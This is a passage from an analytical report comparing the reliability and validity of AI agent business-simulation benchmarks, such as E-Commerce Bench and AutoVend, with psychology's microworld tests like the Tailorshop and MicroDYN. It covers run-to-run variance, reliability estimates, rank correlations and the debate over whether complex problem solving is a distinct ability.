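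| Model | Average assets (¥ thousand) | Standard deviation (¥ thousand) | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,431 | 314 | 0 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | 805 | 188 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 702 | 689 | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 498 | 231 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 416 | 111 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 258 | 266 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 165 | 134 | 0 of 5 |

Fable 5 is in second place, ¥103,000 ahead of GPT-5.5 in third. The standard error of this gap is about ¥319,000 (√(188² ÷ 5 + 689² ÷ 5), in thousands of yen), which is how far the gap would typically move if Fan and colleagues repeated all ten runs. A gap should be at least twice its standard error before anyone treats it as real, and somewhat more with so few runs. This one is a third of its standard error, so these runs are not enough to tell which model is better. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Fable 5 is nearly four times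 its standard error.

GPT-5.5's average of ¥702,000 does not represent a typical run. Both of its bankruptcies came on day 17, before the agent had received any revenue. If those two runs ended with roughly nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.17 million, well above Fable 5's average. A single run would have shown either an early failure or one of the best results in the field.

Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy, and four models accounted for all of them. Three of these models each went bankrupt in two of their five runs. If that is their true rate, a single run would end without a bankruptcy 60 per cent of the time. Even five runs without a bankruptcy are only limited evidence that a model is reliable, because a model that goes bankrupt in one run out of five on average still has a 33 per cent chance of avoiding it in all five.

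A simulated year also contains thousands of smaller decisions, and counting them separately is the same mistake as counting the months of the Tailorshop separately. The agents made 1,141 agreements with dishonest suppliers over the 90 runs. In 943 of these, the agent dealt with the same supplier at least twice over the same product. Much of the total therefore comes from agents returning to suppliers they should have dropped, so the agreements are not 1,141 independent tests of whether an agent can spot fraud. For 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending that went to dishonest suppliers had a standard deviation larger than its average. This makes the fraud measure even less stable than total assets, although it seems to rest on far more data.

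### Estimating the reliability of one run

The averages and standard deviations that Fan and colleagues published are enough for a rough estimate of single-run reliability. The calculation is new and does not come from their paper. It uses thousands of yuan, squared because variation is measured in squares:

1. The average of the 18 squared standard deviations is 48,833. This is the chance variation in a single run.
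2. The variance of the 18 model averages is 120,325. Some of this is also chance, because each average rests on only five runs. That part is 48,833 ÷ 5, or 9,767, which leaves 110,558 for stable differences between models.
3. The reliability of one run is 110,558 ÷ (110,558 + 48,833), or 0.69.

This is close to the 0.67 for the Tailorshop, but it depends heavily on two models.

| Models included | Reliability of one run | Reliability of the five-run average | Runs needed for 0.90 |
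|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 4 |
| Without GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 | 0.81 | 11 |
| Without GPT-5.5 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned so much more than the others that it accounts for a large part of the stable differences between models. Without it, more than half of the variation between single runs is chance. GPT-5.5 lowers the stability of the scores, because its mix of bankruptcies and very good years accounts for more than half of all the chance variation. Converting assets into ranks, as Süß and Kretzschmar did, would limit the influence of such extremes, but it requires the results of all 90 runs, not just the averages.

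The calculation is a form of the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting as standard with agent results. The paper's examples are GAIA and FRAMES, two sets of questions that agents answer by searching and using tools. Stability on these varied with task difficulty and model capability, so a coefficient from one group of models may not hold for another.

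The number of runs needed also depends on what the evaluator wants to decide. Five runs were plenty to separate GPT-5.6 Sol from Fable 5. But GLM 5.2 at its "high" setting averaged ¥301,000 and Kimi K3 averaged ¥265,000, with standard deviations of ¥124,000 and ¥110,000. Each model would need about 85 runs for the ¥36,000 gap to reach twice its standard error. Few evaluators will pay for 85 simulated years per model, so reporting the two as tied would be more sensible.

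### Vending machines and programming tasks

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in a second business simulation, in which agents managed a network of vending machines for 180 simulated days, with three runs for each of five models. The standard deviation of final net assets was about 11 per cent of the average for three models, 20 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 46 per cent for Kimi K3.

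Shi and colleagues also ran a simple program that restocks the machines by fixed rules. Its results varied by only 1.1 per cent across three different sequences of random customer demand. The agents' results varied at least ten times as much, even though their runs all used the same random seed. So most of the instability probably comes from the agents' own decisions, which also affect how many customers they attract, rather than from random demand.

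Three runs per model are enough to support some conclusions. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule-based program in all three of its runs, and none of the other models' 12 runs did. The order of the other models is much less certain. GLM-5.3-Flash finished ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by about 14,500 yuan, but the standard error of that gap is about 18,000 yuan. The same reliability calculation gives 0.90 for a single run with all five models and 0.39 without GPT-6.1 Sol. Both figures are imprecise with so few models, but the drop again shows how much one outstanding model can raise a test's apparent reliability.

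Scores are more stable on tests made up of many separate tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six combinations of model and harness on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The same agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where the model is supposed to pick the most likely next word every time.

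This spread is small compared with that of the business simulations, in large part because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 500 tasks. Even if an agent's success on each task were a coin toss, the standard deviation of its total would be only 2.2 points. In a simulated company, bad luck in one month carries over into the next, so it cancels out less. The spread on programming tasks still matters when the claimed improvements are small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives the example of a rise from 31 to 33 per cent, which could come from luck alone.

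### Repeating one world or changing it

The 0.69 for E-Commerce Bench and the 0.67 for the Tailorshop measure different things, because the students changed factories between runs while the agents stayed in the same world. A student who did well only because the first factory suited them would probably have done worse in the second, which would have lowered the correlation. A model whose habits happen to suit the one year in E-Commerce Bench benefits in every run, and the calculation counts that benefit as a stable difference between models.

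Generalizability theory treats these as separate sources of error. *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) applies the theory to tests of soldiers' job performance, where a score can also depend on more than one kind of circumstance. The agents' single-run scores vary for three reasons: models differ in general, they differ in how well they suit this year, and chance affects each run. Repeating the year reduces only the variation due to chance.

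Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.69 came from differences in how well the models suited this particular year. The reliability of one run as a measure of trading in general would then be 0.54. Averaging five runs of the same year would raise it to 0.72, compared with the 0.92 in the table, and no number of runs of that year could raise it above 0.78. The 0.15 is an invented figure, since the real one can't be estimated from a single world. Unless the real figure is zero, 0.69 overstates how well one run would predict the order of the models in a different year.

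The rule-based program in AutoVend had nearly the same results across seeds, but this does not establish how stable scores are more generally. The seeds changed the random demand but not the machines, their locations or the catalogue. Results from a program that follows fixed rules also show little about whether the ranking of agents that behave differently would change.

Spreading the runs over several worlds would take no more simulated time. Ten runs per model could cover five different years twice each. The two runs of each year would show how much an agent's score varies by chance, and comparing the years would show whether the models keep the same ranking when the products and suppliers change.

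## Correlational studies: what a microworld score measures

About two thirds of the variation in Tailorshop scores comes from lasting differences between students. These may be differences in reasoning ability, in knowledge of business, or in a talent for complex situations that no other test measures. To tell these apart, psychologists gave the same people several tests and checked which scores were correlated.

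### How a missing correlation became a new ability

The first studies of this kind found correlations close to zero between microworld scores and intelligence test scores. Dörner and his colleagues took this as support for operative intelligence, arguing that the scores should have correlated if microworlds measured ordinary intelligence.

But a score that is mostly chance, like a throw of dice, won't correlate with intelligence or anything else. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that microworlds measure an overlooked ability, and the pioneers had no evidence that their scores weren't mostly chance.

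Süß and Kretzschmar explain why the early studies could have missed a real relationship. Most relied on a single run, and the score from one run depends a lot on luck. Several used a broad measure of general intelligence, although only part of it matters for running a factory. Participants given a vague goal may also have pursued something the researchers did not score.

Small samples made this worse. Among the Berlin students, general intelligence correlated with Tailorshop performance at only 0.22, even with two runs combined. Lohhausen had 48 mayors, and in a sample of that size a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. If the true correlation is 0.22, a study that small will find a significant result only about one time in three.

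Larger samples contradicted the early reading. In *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between the two. Süß and Kretzschmar give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.49, which excludes zero.

The average combines kinds of simulation with very different correlations, including 0.58 for minimal complex systems and 0.34 for realistic microworlds. Intelligence therefore shares about 34 per cent of the variation in scores on the former and 12 per cent on the latter. Unreliable scores explain some of the gap. If a realistic microworld has a reliability of 0.5, correcting for this raises 0.34 to 0.48. The 0.58 would also rise, but less, because tests made of many small simulations are more reliable. Süß and Kretzschmar think much of the rest is explained by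 prior knowledge, which helps people run a simulated shirt factory but is no use in a tiny invented system.

### Matching the predictor to what it predicts

The Brunswik symmetry principle, named after the psychologist Egon Brunswik, holds that a predictor should be as broad or as narrow as the thing it predicts. A pupil's average grade across all subjects is a poor guide to success in a physics degree, because it includes French and art. Marks in mathematics and physics alone would do better. But those two marks would be too narrow to predict next year's average across all subjects.

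The Berlin study's intelligence test covered four operations (reasoning, creativity, memory and speed), each with verbal, numerical and figural material. Reasoning correlated with Tailorshop performance at 0.34, creativity at 0.22, speed at 0.08 and memory at −0.03. An overall score, which mixes in the abilities that don't help, explained only 5 per cent of the variation in performance. Weighting the four operations separately raised this to 15 per cent with the same answers. Numerical reasoning correlated most strongly with performance, at 0.36, or 0.43 after correction for measurement error.

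The size of this effect depends on how broad the measure of intelligence is. Stadler and colleagues found no significant difference between measures of intelligence, and the average correlation for reasoning was 0.47, hardly above the 0.43 overall. In Süß and Kretzschmar's second study, the overall score came only from reasoning and speed tasks, and it predicted performance almost as well as reasoning did (0.33 and 0.34). If many earlier studies also measured "general intelligence" mainly with reasoning puzzles, their overall scores included little that was irrelevant, which may explain the small difference Stadler and colleagues found.

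Symmetry may also explain why three studies disagreed about whether working memory and reasoning each contribute to microworld performance. In *The Impact of Symmetry*, Zech, Bühner and colleagues (2017) point out that the studies also measured these abilities at different levels of breadth. Kretzschmar and Nebe (2021), in *Working Memory, Fluid Reasoning, and Complex Problem Solving*, then tried 16 combinations of measures on 152 people. Working memory helped explain performance beyond reasoning in only two of them. A researcher who chose either of those would have reported the opposite of what most of the others show.

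### The shirt factory: reasoning and knowledge

For the Tailorshop, Süß and Kretzschmar measured the students' knowledge as well as their reasoning. A 25-question test covered economic terms. A longer test, which the students took before and after their two runs, covered the factory itself. They had to say, for instance, whether higher wages affect production, and which of six sets of decisions would best reduce the stock of unsold shirts.

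Knowledge predicted performance better than intelligence did. The total score on the factory knowledge test taken before the runs correlated with performance at 0.51, and the score on the general economics test correlated at 0.36. Together, the knowledge tests explained 34 per cent of the variation in performance, more than twice as much as the four intelligence scales.

Süß and Kretzschmar then used a path model, which assumes a causal order among the variables and splits each correlation into a direct part and parts that run through other variables. They conclude that reasoning affected performance mainly through knowledge. Students who reason well may have learned more economics over the years, or they may be better at working out from general knowledge how this factory behaves.

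The published correlations allow a rough check of how much "mainly" means. They imply a path of about 0.42 from reasoning to knowledge of the factory. The path from that knowledge to performance is 0.40, so the indirect route contributes 0.42 × 0.40, or 0.17. The direct path from reasoning to performance contributes 0.12, and the overlap between reasoning and economics contributes about 0.06. Apart from rounding, these add up to the observed correlation of 0.34. About two thirds of the effect runs through knowledge. With 137 students, the direct path is too small to distinguish from zero, but that is weak evidence that it is absent.

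A good score on the first factory test could partly reflect quick reasoning about a new factory rather than prior knowledge. The students took the test after detailed instructions and two practice months, and two of the three groups had extra opportunities to learn about the system. The economics test is a better measure of prior knowledge, and it had a direct path of 0.22 to performance even after the model accounted for reasoning and factory knowledge.

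### The forest: a world with invented names

In the second study, 152 students from Magdeburg ran a forestry company with five forests for 50 simulated months in FSYS, a microworld with 85 variables. Its trees, pests and fertilisers are invented, and an information system inside the program supplies the necessary facts about them, so knowing that real spruce grows quickly gives no advantage.

In FSYS, general forestry knowledge correlated with performance at only 0.16, which could be chance. Reasoning correlated with performance at 0.34, the same as in the Tailorshop, although in FSYS it could not have helped through knowledge of real forests. FSYS presents much of its information in diagrams, and performance correlated at 0.37 with figural tasks but only 0.07 with verbal ones.

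The contrast between the two studies suggests, but does not establish, that realism makes prior knowledge useful. The two knowledge tests differed, and with samples of this size, a gap as large as the one between 0.36 and 0.16 would arise by chance about one time in ten. However, an earlier study of FSYS found a similarly low correlation of 0.13 with forestry knowledge, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

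Knowledge of FSYS itself correlated with performance at 0.51, the same as in the Tailorshop. But the students took the knowledge test after running the company, so the correlation can't show whether knowledge led to success or success gave them more to learn from.

### Is there a separate problem-solving ability?

The best argument that complex problem solving is a separate ability is that intelligence leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. Even for minimal complex systems, the correlation with intelligence is only 0.58, and some researchers who use such tests find that scores predict school grades beyond what reasoning predicts. If complex problem solving were just reasoning, the correlation should be much closer to 1, and the scores should add little to the prediction of grades.

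But the leftover variation counts as an ability only if it reflects the same thing in different simulations. Süß and Kretzschmar require a new ability to be stable over time, appear across different tasks, go beyond established abilities, and improve the prediction of real outcomes. Classical microworlds do badly on the first three criteria. Over a year, Tailorshop scores were much less stable than reasoning scores, and intelligence and knowledge fully explained the stable part.

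Agreement between simulations is weaker still. Süß and Kretzschmar report a 1996 study in which Wittmann, Süß and Oberauer gave the same students three simulations: the Tailorshop; PowerPlant, a coal-fired power station; and LEARN!, a high-technology company with more than 2,000 variables. The scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. If each simulation had a reliability of 0.67, correcting for random measurement error would raise these correlations to between 0.33 and 0.57, so any two simulations would still share at most a third of their variation. Random error therefore doesn't fully explain the low correlations, and much of what each simulation measured consistently was specific to that simulation.

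Ordinary intelligence accounted for most of what the three simulations had in common. In a later analysis of the same data, the common factor had paths of 0.54 from general intelligence, 0.76 from reasoning and 0.25 from creativity. These influences are independent in the model, so their squares can be added to show that they explain about 93 per cent of the factor's variance, which leaves very little for a separate ability. The *Beyond IQ* study supports this, with a correlation of 0.86 between intelligence and what the shirt factory and the space flight had in common.

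The case against a separate ability is therefore much stronger for classical microworlds. A score seems to combine reasoning, knowledge of the subject, familiarity with the simulation and luck.

### Capability profiles in E-Commerce Bench

If business simulations for agents work the same way, total assets should combine several components, and models should rank differently on each. Agents that know more about the simulated trade should have an advantage, and model rankings should change from one simulation to another.

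The separate measures in E-Commerce Bench make it possible to check the mixture. Fan and colleagues measure bargaining by how far the agent pushes the price from the reference price towards the supplier's minimum. They measure fraud avoidance by the share of spending that goes to dishonest suppliers, and solvency by the largest fall in assets relative to their peak. For returns, they count those that the agent causes by its own pricing. For learning, they compare the prices of repeat purchases with the best price the agent had already obtained. The rank correlations in the table were calculated for this report from the published averages of the 18 models.

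| Measure | Best model | Its rank on assets | Rank of GPT-5.6 Sol, the top earner | Rank correlation with assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 | 7 | 0.68 |
| Solvency | GLM 5.2 (high) | 6 | 9 | 0.54 |
| Fraud avoidance | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 | 16 | 0.40 |
| Learning | Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 5 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Few returns | Qwen3.7-Max | 13 | 17 | 0.28 |
| Profit per tool call | Fable 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.98 |

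Profit per tool call is weak evidence here because it is calculated from the assets. The other five measures support the prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol earned by far the most, although 18 per cent of its spending went to dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 sent them 0.1 per cent and was the best negotiator, but it finished eighth. It made the fewest tool calls of any model, 1,023 a year compared with 3,668 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Total assets therefore also reflect how much an agent does, which none of the other measures counts directly.

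The rules of the simulation determine how much each weakness costs. Dishonest suppliers often deliver most of the goods, and those that overcharge still stay within the range of prices that honest suppliers charge, so an agent can lose money to them and still profit from the goods it receives. If the fraud had been harsher, the same behaviour could have ruined GPT-5.6 Sol.

These measures partly describe an agent's strategy, so some low ranks may result from sensible decisions rather than a lack of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol charged high prices and had the largest refund bill, ¥1.62 million, but a price that causes more returns can still bring in more money. A large cash reserve protects against bankruptcy but slows growth. Among the models that never went bankrupt, the two highest earners kept the smallest average reserves.

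The five measures also agree only weakly with one another. Their average rank correlation is 0.31, and the correlation between fraud avoidance and learning is zero. This is similar to the agreement between the Tailorshop, PowerPlant and LEARN!, but the evidence here is weaker. With 18 models, a correlation below about 0.47 could easily be due to chance, and the fraud measure varies so much between runs that it would correlate weakly with anything. The true agreement is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher before total assets could be treated as a measure of a single ability.

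Doing well on most of the parts does not guarantee a good total, either. GPT-5.5 ranked fifth for bargaining and third for learning, but it ran out of cash and went bankrupt in two of its five runs. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, found the same problem across 27 papers on agent evaluation. In an example from 2024, GPT-4 could often meet a single requirement of a travel plan, such as the budget, but met all of them in only 0.6 per cent of plans.

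The prediction about prior knowledge is harder to check because none of these measures tests what a model already knows about online trading. The products come from a real Chinese marketplace, so such knowledge could well help. Following the example of FSYS, evaluators could run the same year with invented goods and see which models' results fall most. The differences may be smaller than among students, since all leading models were trained on a great deal of text about business.

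### Common factors across agent benchmarks

To test whether models rank differently in different sandboxes, researchers need results for the same models in several of them. The five models in AutoVend overlap too little with the 18 in E-Commerce Bench to compare the two. Benchmarks of other kinds of agent work provide more data, and many of them agree with one another far better than the classical microworlds do.

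On the leaderboard that Zhu analysed, the average rank correlation between the twelve benchmarks was 0.79. The four benchmarks of paid work and tool use correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. Researchers often summarise such results by the share of all variation that lies along a single line from weak to strong models, called the first principal component. This share would be 100 per cent if all tests ranked and spaced the models identically. For human intelligence tests, it is typically 40 to 60 per cent, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

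Results for AI models vary widely. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) collected results from 30 agent benchmarks and analysed them individually and in five groups, including programming and office work. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined agent safety tests together with measures of capability.

| Source | What the scores cover | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
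| Zhu | 12 benchmarks, 4 of them of paid work or tool use | 96 | 79% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 54 benchmarks, one harness | 8 | 74% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | 5 groups of agent benchmarks | 55 | 55% |
| *Safety, or Just Capability?* | Agent safety and capability | 18 | 49% |
| Krsteski and colleagues | 9 to 28 single agent benchmarks | 162 to 169 | 25–34% |

The 74 per cent figure rests on only eight models, and with so few, one or two very strong or very weak ones can produce a large first component. The lowest figure, 25 to 34 per cent for single benchmarks, is probably well below the true one, because Krsteski and colleagues had no result for many combinations of model and benchmark and filled each gap with the benchmark's average. If two benchmarks agreed perfectly but each lacked results for a random half of the models, filling the gaps this way would cut their correlation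 from 1 to about 0.5.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which ranks models separately on each of nine benchmarks, falls between these extremes. Hardy and colleagues analysed the nine benchmarks together and estimated that one benchmark ranks models for agent work in general with a reliability of 0.44. If the errors are independent, two of the benchmarks should also correlate at roughly 0.44. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine would raise the reliability to 0.75. A single agent benchmark is therefore a fairly poor guide to the others, though probably a better one than the Tailorshop was to PowerPlant.

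Correlations between benchmarks are lowest for safety, with a median of 0.22, and a standard check against random data found no common factor. General task ability evidently doesn't determine whether an agent refuses harmful tasks, so a high score in a business sandbox is little evidence of safe behaviour.

Symmetry may matter for agents too. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predicted the scores of 14 models on four agent benchmarks from short questions that need no tools. They searched nearly 60,000 questions from 19 sources and selected those whose results best matched each agent benchmark. The predicted and actual rankings correlated above 0.80, even though each prediction was fitted without the model concerned. *APTBench* (2025), by contrast, compared whole tests of knowledge, code and mathematics with agent benchmarks and found weak, mostly negative correlations.

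This looks like the difference between overall intelligence and numerical reasoning in the Tailorshop, but it could also be explained by how much the models in each comparison differ in general strength. Almost any set of questions will correctly rank models that differ greatly, while even good questions may fail to rank models that are about equally strong.

### When a general factor hides the differences

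The strong general factor may be the main difference between models and people as test takers, and much of its strength comes from comparing older models with newer ones. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 75 to 60 per cent, though with so few models the size of the drop is very uncertain. Zhu also cites Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), in which removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

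An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose general strength accounts for 0.8 of the variation in scores from each of two sandboxes, and skills specific to each sandbox account for 0.2. Across all models, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.80. Among only the leading models from the same few months, tested in the same two sandboxes, variation in general strength might fall to 0.1 while the specific part stays at 0.2. The correlation would then drop to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 0.33.

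Krakauer reports signs that specialisation is also growing. The first component of four standard tests explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived. However, the later group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend.

A company choosing an agent usually compares leading models of about the same age. The weak agreement within E-Commerce Bench is more relevant here than the high correlations on large leaderboards. Almost any sandbox will show that this year's best model is stronger than one from two years ago. To choose between two current models, the company needs a test whose mix of bargaining, fraud, cash management and workload resembles its own business.

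## One complex simulation or many simple ones: the comparison studies

A year-long business simulation can reproduce the mix of tasks in a company's trade, but a single run gives an unreliable score. Psychologists had the same problem with the Tailorshop simulation, and some of them replaced it with many small ones. This made the scores more reliable, but it started a dispute over whether they still reflected complex problem solving. The dispute matters for evaluating agents because most agent benchmarks also consist of many short tasks.

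### How MicroDYN works

The most widely used test of this kind is MicroDYN. Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke (2012), in *Complex problem solving — More than reasoning?*, used a version with eight tasks of about five minutes each. Every task has a new system with two or three inputs to set and two or three outputs to watch. In one task, the inputs are three kinds of handball training, and the outputs are the team's motivation, power of throw and exhaustion. The inputs are labelled training A, B and C, so knowing about handball doesn't help.

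A task has three parts:

1. For about three minutes, the test taker explores the system without any target. Each input has a slider from −2 to +2, and after every click on "apply" the program shows how the outputs have changed.
2. While exploring, the test taker draws arrows between inputs and outputs to show what affects what.
3. The program then shows the correct diagram and sets target values for the outputs, which the test taker has four steps to reach.

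Each part earns full credit or none. The diagram, for instance, has to be completely correct.

The third task in the study follows these equations:

X next round = X now + 2 × A + 2 × B

Y next round = Y now + 2 × B

Z next round = Z now + 2 × C

Suppose all three outputs start at 10 and the test taker changes one input at a time:

| Round | A | B | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 10 | 10 | 10 |
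| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 12 | 12 |

Only X changes in round 1, so A affects only X. Round 2 shows that B affects X and Y, and round 3 shows that C affects Z, so three rounds reveal the whole system. If the test taker had set all three inputs to 1 at once, X would have risen by 4 and Y and Z by 2 each. Many diagrams would fit that result, including one in which A alone affects all three outputs.

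The control part is then simple arithmetic. Suppose the outputs start at 10 again and the targets are 20 for X, 14 for Y and 8 for Z. Setting A to 2, B to 2 and C to −1 brings Y and Z to their targets and X to 18. A second step with A at 1 and B and C at 0 brings X to 20, leaving two steps unused.

### One strategy and 222 students

Psychologists call this strategy VOTAT, short for "vary one thing at a time". Wüstenberg and colleagues gave the eight tasks to 222 students, most of them in the social sciences, and counted a student as using the strategy in a task if they varied each input on its own at least once. Across the whole test, using the strategy correlated at 0.97 with drawing correct diagrams, after correction for measurement error. Because this correlation was so high, the researchers dropped the strategy score from their later analyses.

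The strategy did not always lead to the right diagram, however. In the first five tasks, 81 to 90 per cent of the students drew it correctly. In the last three, about 90 per cent used the strategy, but only 21, 29 and 7 per cent drew the correct diagram. These tasks include outputs that change by themselves or affect each other. In the eighth, Z grows by a third every round:

Z next round = 1.33 × Z now + 2 × C

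If Z is at 10 and a student changes only A, Z rises to 13.3. If the student then changes only B, Z rises to 17.7. Neither input affects Z, but a student who assumes an input caused every change may draw false arrows from A and B to Z. Setting all inputs to zero for one round would show that Z grows on its own.

The correlation of 0.97 is compatible with these low success rates because a correlation depends on which students do better than others, not on how many succeed. After the easy first task, students who didn't use the strategy had an average chance of 3.4 per cent of drawing a correct diagram. The strategy was therefore nearly necessary, but it was not enough in the last three tasks, so Funke and colleagues go too far when they write that it guarantees a perfect solution in practically all cases.

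The correlation may also be lower outside universities. Wüstenberg and colleagues point out that their students were above average in ability, and that an earlier study of German high-school students, using a different simulation, found a link of only 0.22 between strategy and knowledge. That study measured knowledge by asking students for predictions instead of diagrams, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

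### The 2015 comparison

Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2015), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared small systems with a classical microworld. They gave German university students three tests made up of small systems and one run of the Tailorshop:

- MicroDYN, with ten tasks.
- The Genetics Lab, which uses the same kind of equations as MicroDYN and has the same best strategy.
- MicroFIN, with two tasks. Its systems switch between separate states, as a ticket machine does when someone presses a button, instead of changing by amounts.

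The three tests of small systems correlated more strongly with each other than with the Tailorshop, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning. They concluded that many small systems give a more valid measure of complex problem solving.

Greiff and Martin had explained the theory behind this conclusion a year earlier. They argued that people cannot work out what causes what in a microworld with up to a thousand variables, so they have to guess or use general reasoning or what they already know about business. None of these is specific to complex problem solving. Small systems with neutral labels remove most of the need for guessing and prior knowledge.

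Two commentaries appeared in 2017, along with a reply from the original team. Funke and colleagues, who had helped to develop both kinds of test, wrote one. Kretzschmar, who had worked on MicroFIN, wrote the other, *Sometimes Less Is Not Enough* (2017).

Funke and colleagues object that the study compared a single run of one microworld with 28 small tasks from three tests. Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2017) reply in *Sometimes More is Too Much* that there were 24 tasks, and they accept that one microworld cannot represent all microworlds. They defend the single run by arguing that several runs would take an hour or considerably more and that people would learn from one run to the next. The Berlin students completed two 50-minute runs, so repeating the Tailorshop is demanding but possible.

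In their reply, Greiff and colleagues also calculate a new ratio, which compares the agreement between tasks from two different tests with the agreement between tasks from the same test. A ratio of 1 would mean that it makes no difference which test a task comes from.

| Pairs of tests | Ratio | Ratio after allowing for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of small systems | 0.60 to 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
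| The Tailorshop and a test of small systems | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.19 to 0.41 |

The gap is large, but for the Tailorshop the calculation treats the months of a single run as separate tasks. The months depend on each other, which makes the agreement within the Tailorshop look too high and so lowers its ratios. Greiff and colleagues reply that they scored the months as Funke and Holt, with Danner, had themselves recommended. They are right that their critics were inconsistent, but the months still depend on each other.

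Kretzschmar adds that the students took the tests under unequal conditions. With the small systems, they had time to explore and took a knowledge test, but with the Tailorshop they apparently did neither. A knowledge test can help people because its questions make them think about how the system works. Greiff and colleagues answer that the Tailorshop did have an exploration phase, which their first paper had not mentioned. They left out the knowledge test because they considered it unreliable, although Kretzschmar cites studies in which people's scores on such a test correlated at 0.67 and 0.70 when they took it twice.

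### Agreement between similar tests

The more basic objection is that the argument for validity is circular. Scores on three spelling tests would correlate better with each other than with scores on an essay, but that wouldn't make spelling the better measure of writing. Funke and colleagues say the results show only that the small systems and the Tailorshop measure somewhat different things. To find out which better measures complex problem solving, researchers would need an outside standard, such as success in a job that requires it.

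Greiff and colleagues reply that their hypothesis could have failed, since all four tests might have correlated equally. They are right, and this makes the pattern a real finding, but the spelling tests would pass the same check.

Funke and colleagues also suspect that MicroDYN produces what psychometricians call a bloated specific, a factor that arises only because the items are nearly the same. If ten items on a questionnaire were rewordings of "Do you enjoy parties?", the answers would agree almost perfectly, and a researcher might mistake enjoyment of parties for a broad trait such as sociability.

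Kretzschmar's reanalysis gives some support to this suspicion. MicroDYN and the Genetics Lab, which are very similar, correlated significantly more strongly with each other than either did with MicroFIN. Similar items therefore account for some of the agreement, but probably not all of it, because MicroFIN still correlated more strongly with the other two than the Tailorshop did. Similar procedures may explain part of the rest, and two MicroFIN tasks are too few to settle the question.

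Greiff and colleagues defend the use of similar items by pointing to the picture puzzles in intelligence tests. Those puzzles also look alike and follow a few construction rules, yet psychologists trust them more than almost any other test. But psychologists trust them because they correlate with many tests that look nothing like them, so the comparison supports MicroDYN only if it does the same.

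The 2015 study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one its authors drew. Tests of small systems share something beyond the reasoning measured by picture puzzles, and the Tailorshop shares less of it. These results do not establish how important that is in running a company. Funke and colleagues discuss the 2015 paper's example of a consultant who restructures a firm, and doubt that anyone could do this by varying one thing at a time.

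### Training to the test

The dispute had practical consequences because the OECD used MicroDYN tasks in PISA 2012, its comparison of 15-year-olds' skills. More than 40 countries took part in the problem-solving test. A commercial version of MicroDYN followed. When governments or employers act on the scores, schools and applicants have a reason to practise, and a test that rewards one simple strategy is easy to practise for. Some people pick up the strategy during the test. In the study of 222 students, the share using it rose from 74 per cent in the first task to 90 per cent in the fifth.

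Better scores after practice can reflect real learning. Wüstenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which pupils learned to vary one thing at a time while investigating how far springs stretch, and then applied the method to other problems. These pupils had learned something useful about experiments, and their scores would mislead only if someone read them as evidence that the pupils could now handle complex problems in general.

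Schoppek and Fischer (2017), in *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks*, tested how far such practice carries over. They paired MicroDYN with Dynamis2, a harder simulation in which the test taker gives invented medicines to control invented substances in the blood. Dynamis2 advances every second for 250 seconds, whether or not the person acts. Randomly assigned groups of about 40 people practised on one simulation. Two days later, each group worked on either the same simulation or the other one.

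People with no practice averaged −0.21 on Dynamis2, on a scale where 0 is about average. Those who had practised on MicroDYN averaged −0.03, and those who had practised on Dynamis2 itself averaged 0.24. The share of the benefit that carried over was therefore:

transfer = (−0.03 + 0.21) ÷ (0.24 + 0.21) = 0.40

Schoppek and Fischer found that practice on the simple test helped people on the hard one, Dynamis2, 40 per cent as much as practice on Dynamis2 itself. They found no transfer from Dynamis2 to the simple test, perhaps because Dynamis2 moves too fast for people to learn a general method from it.

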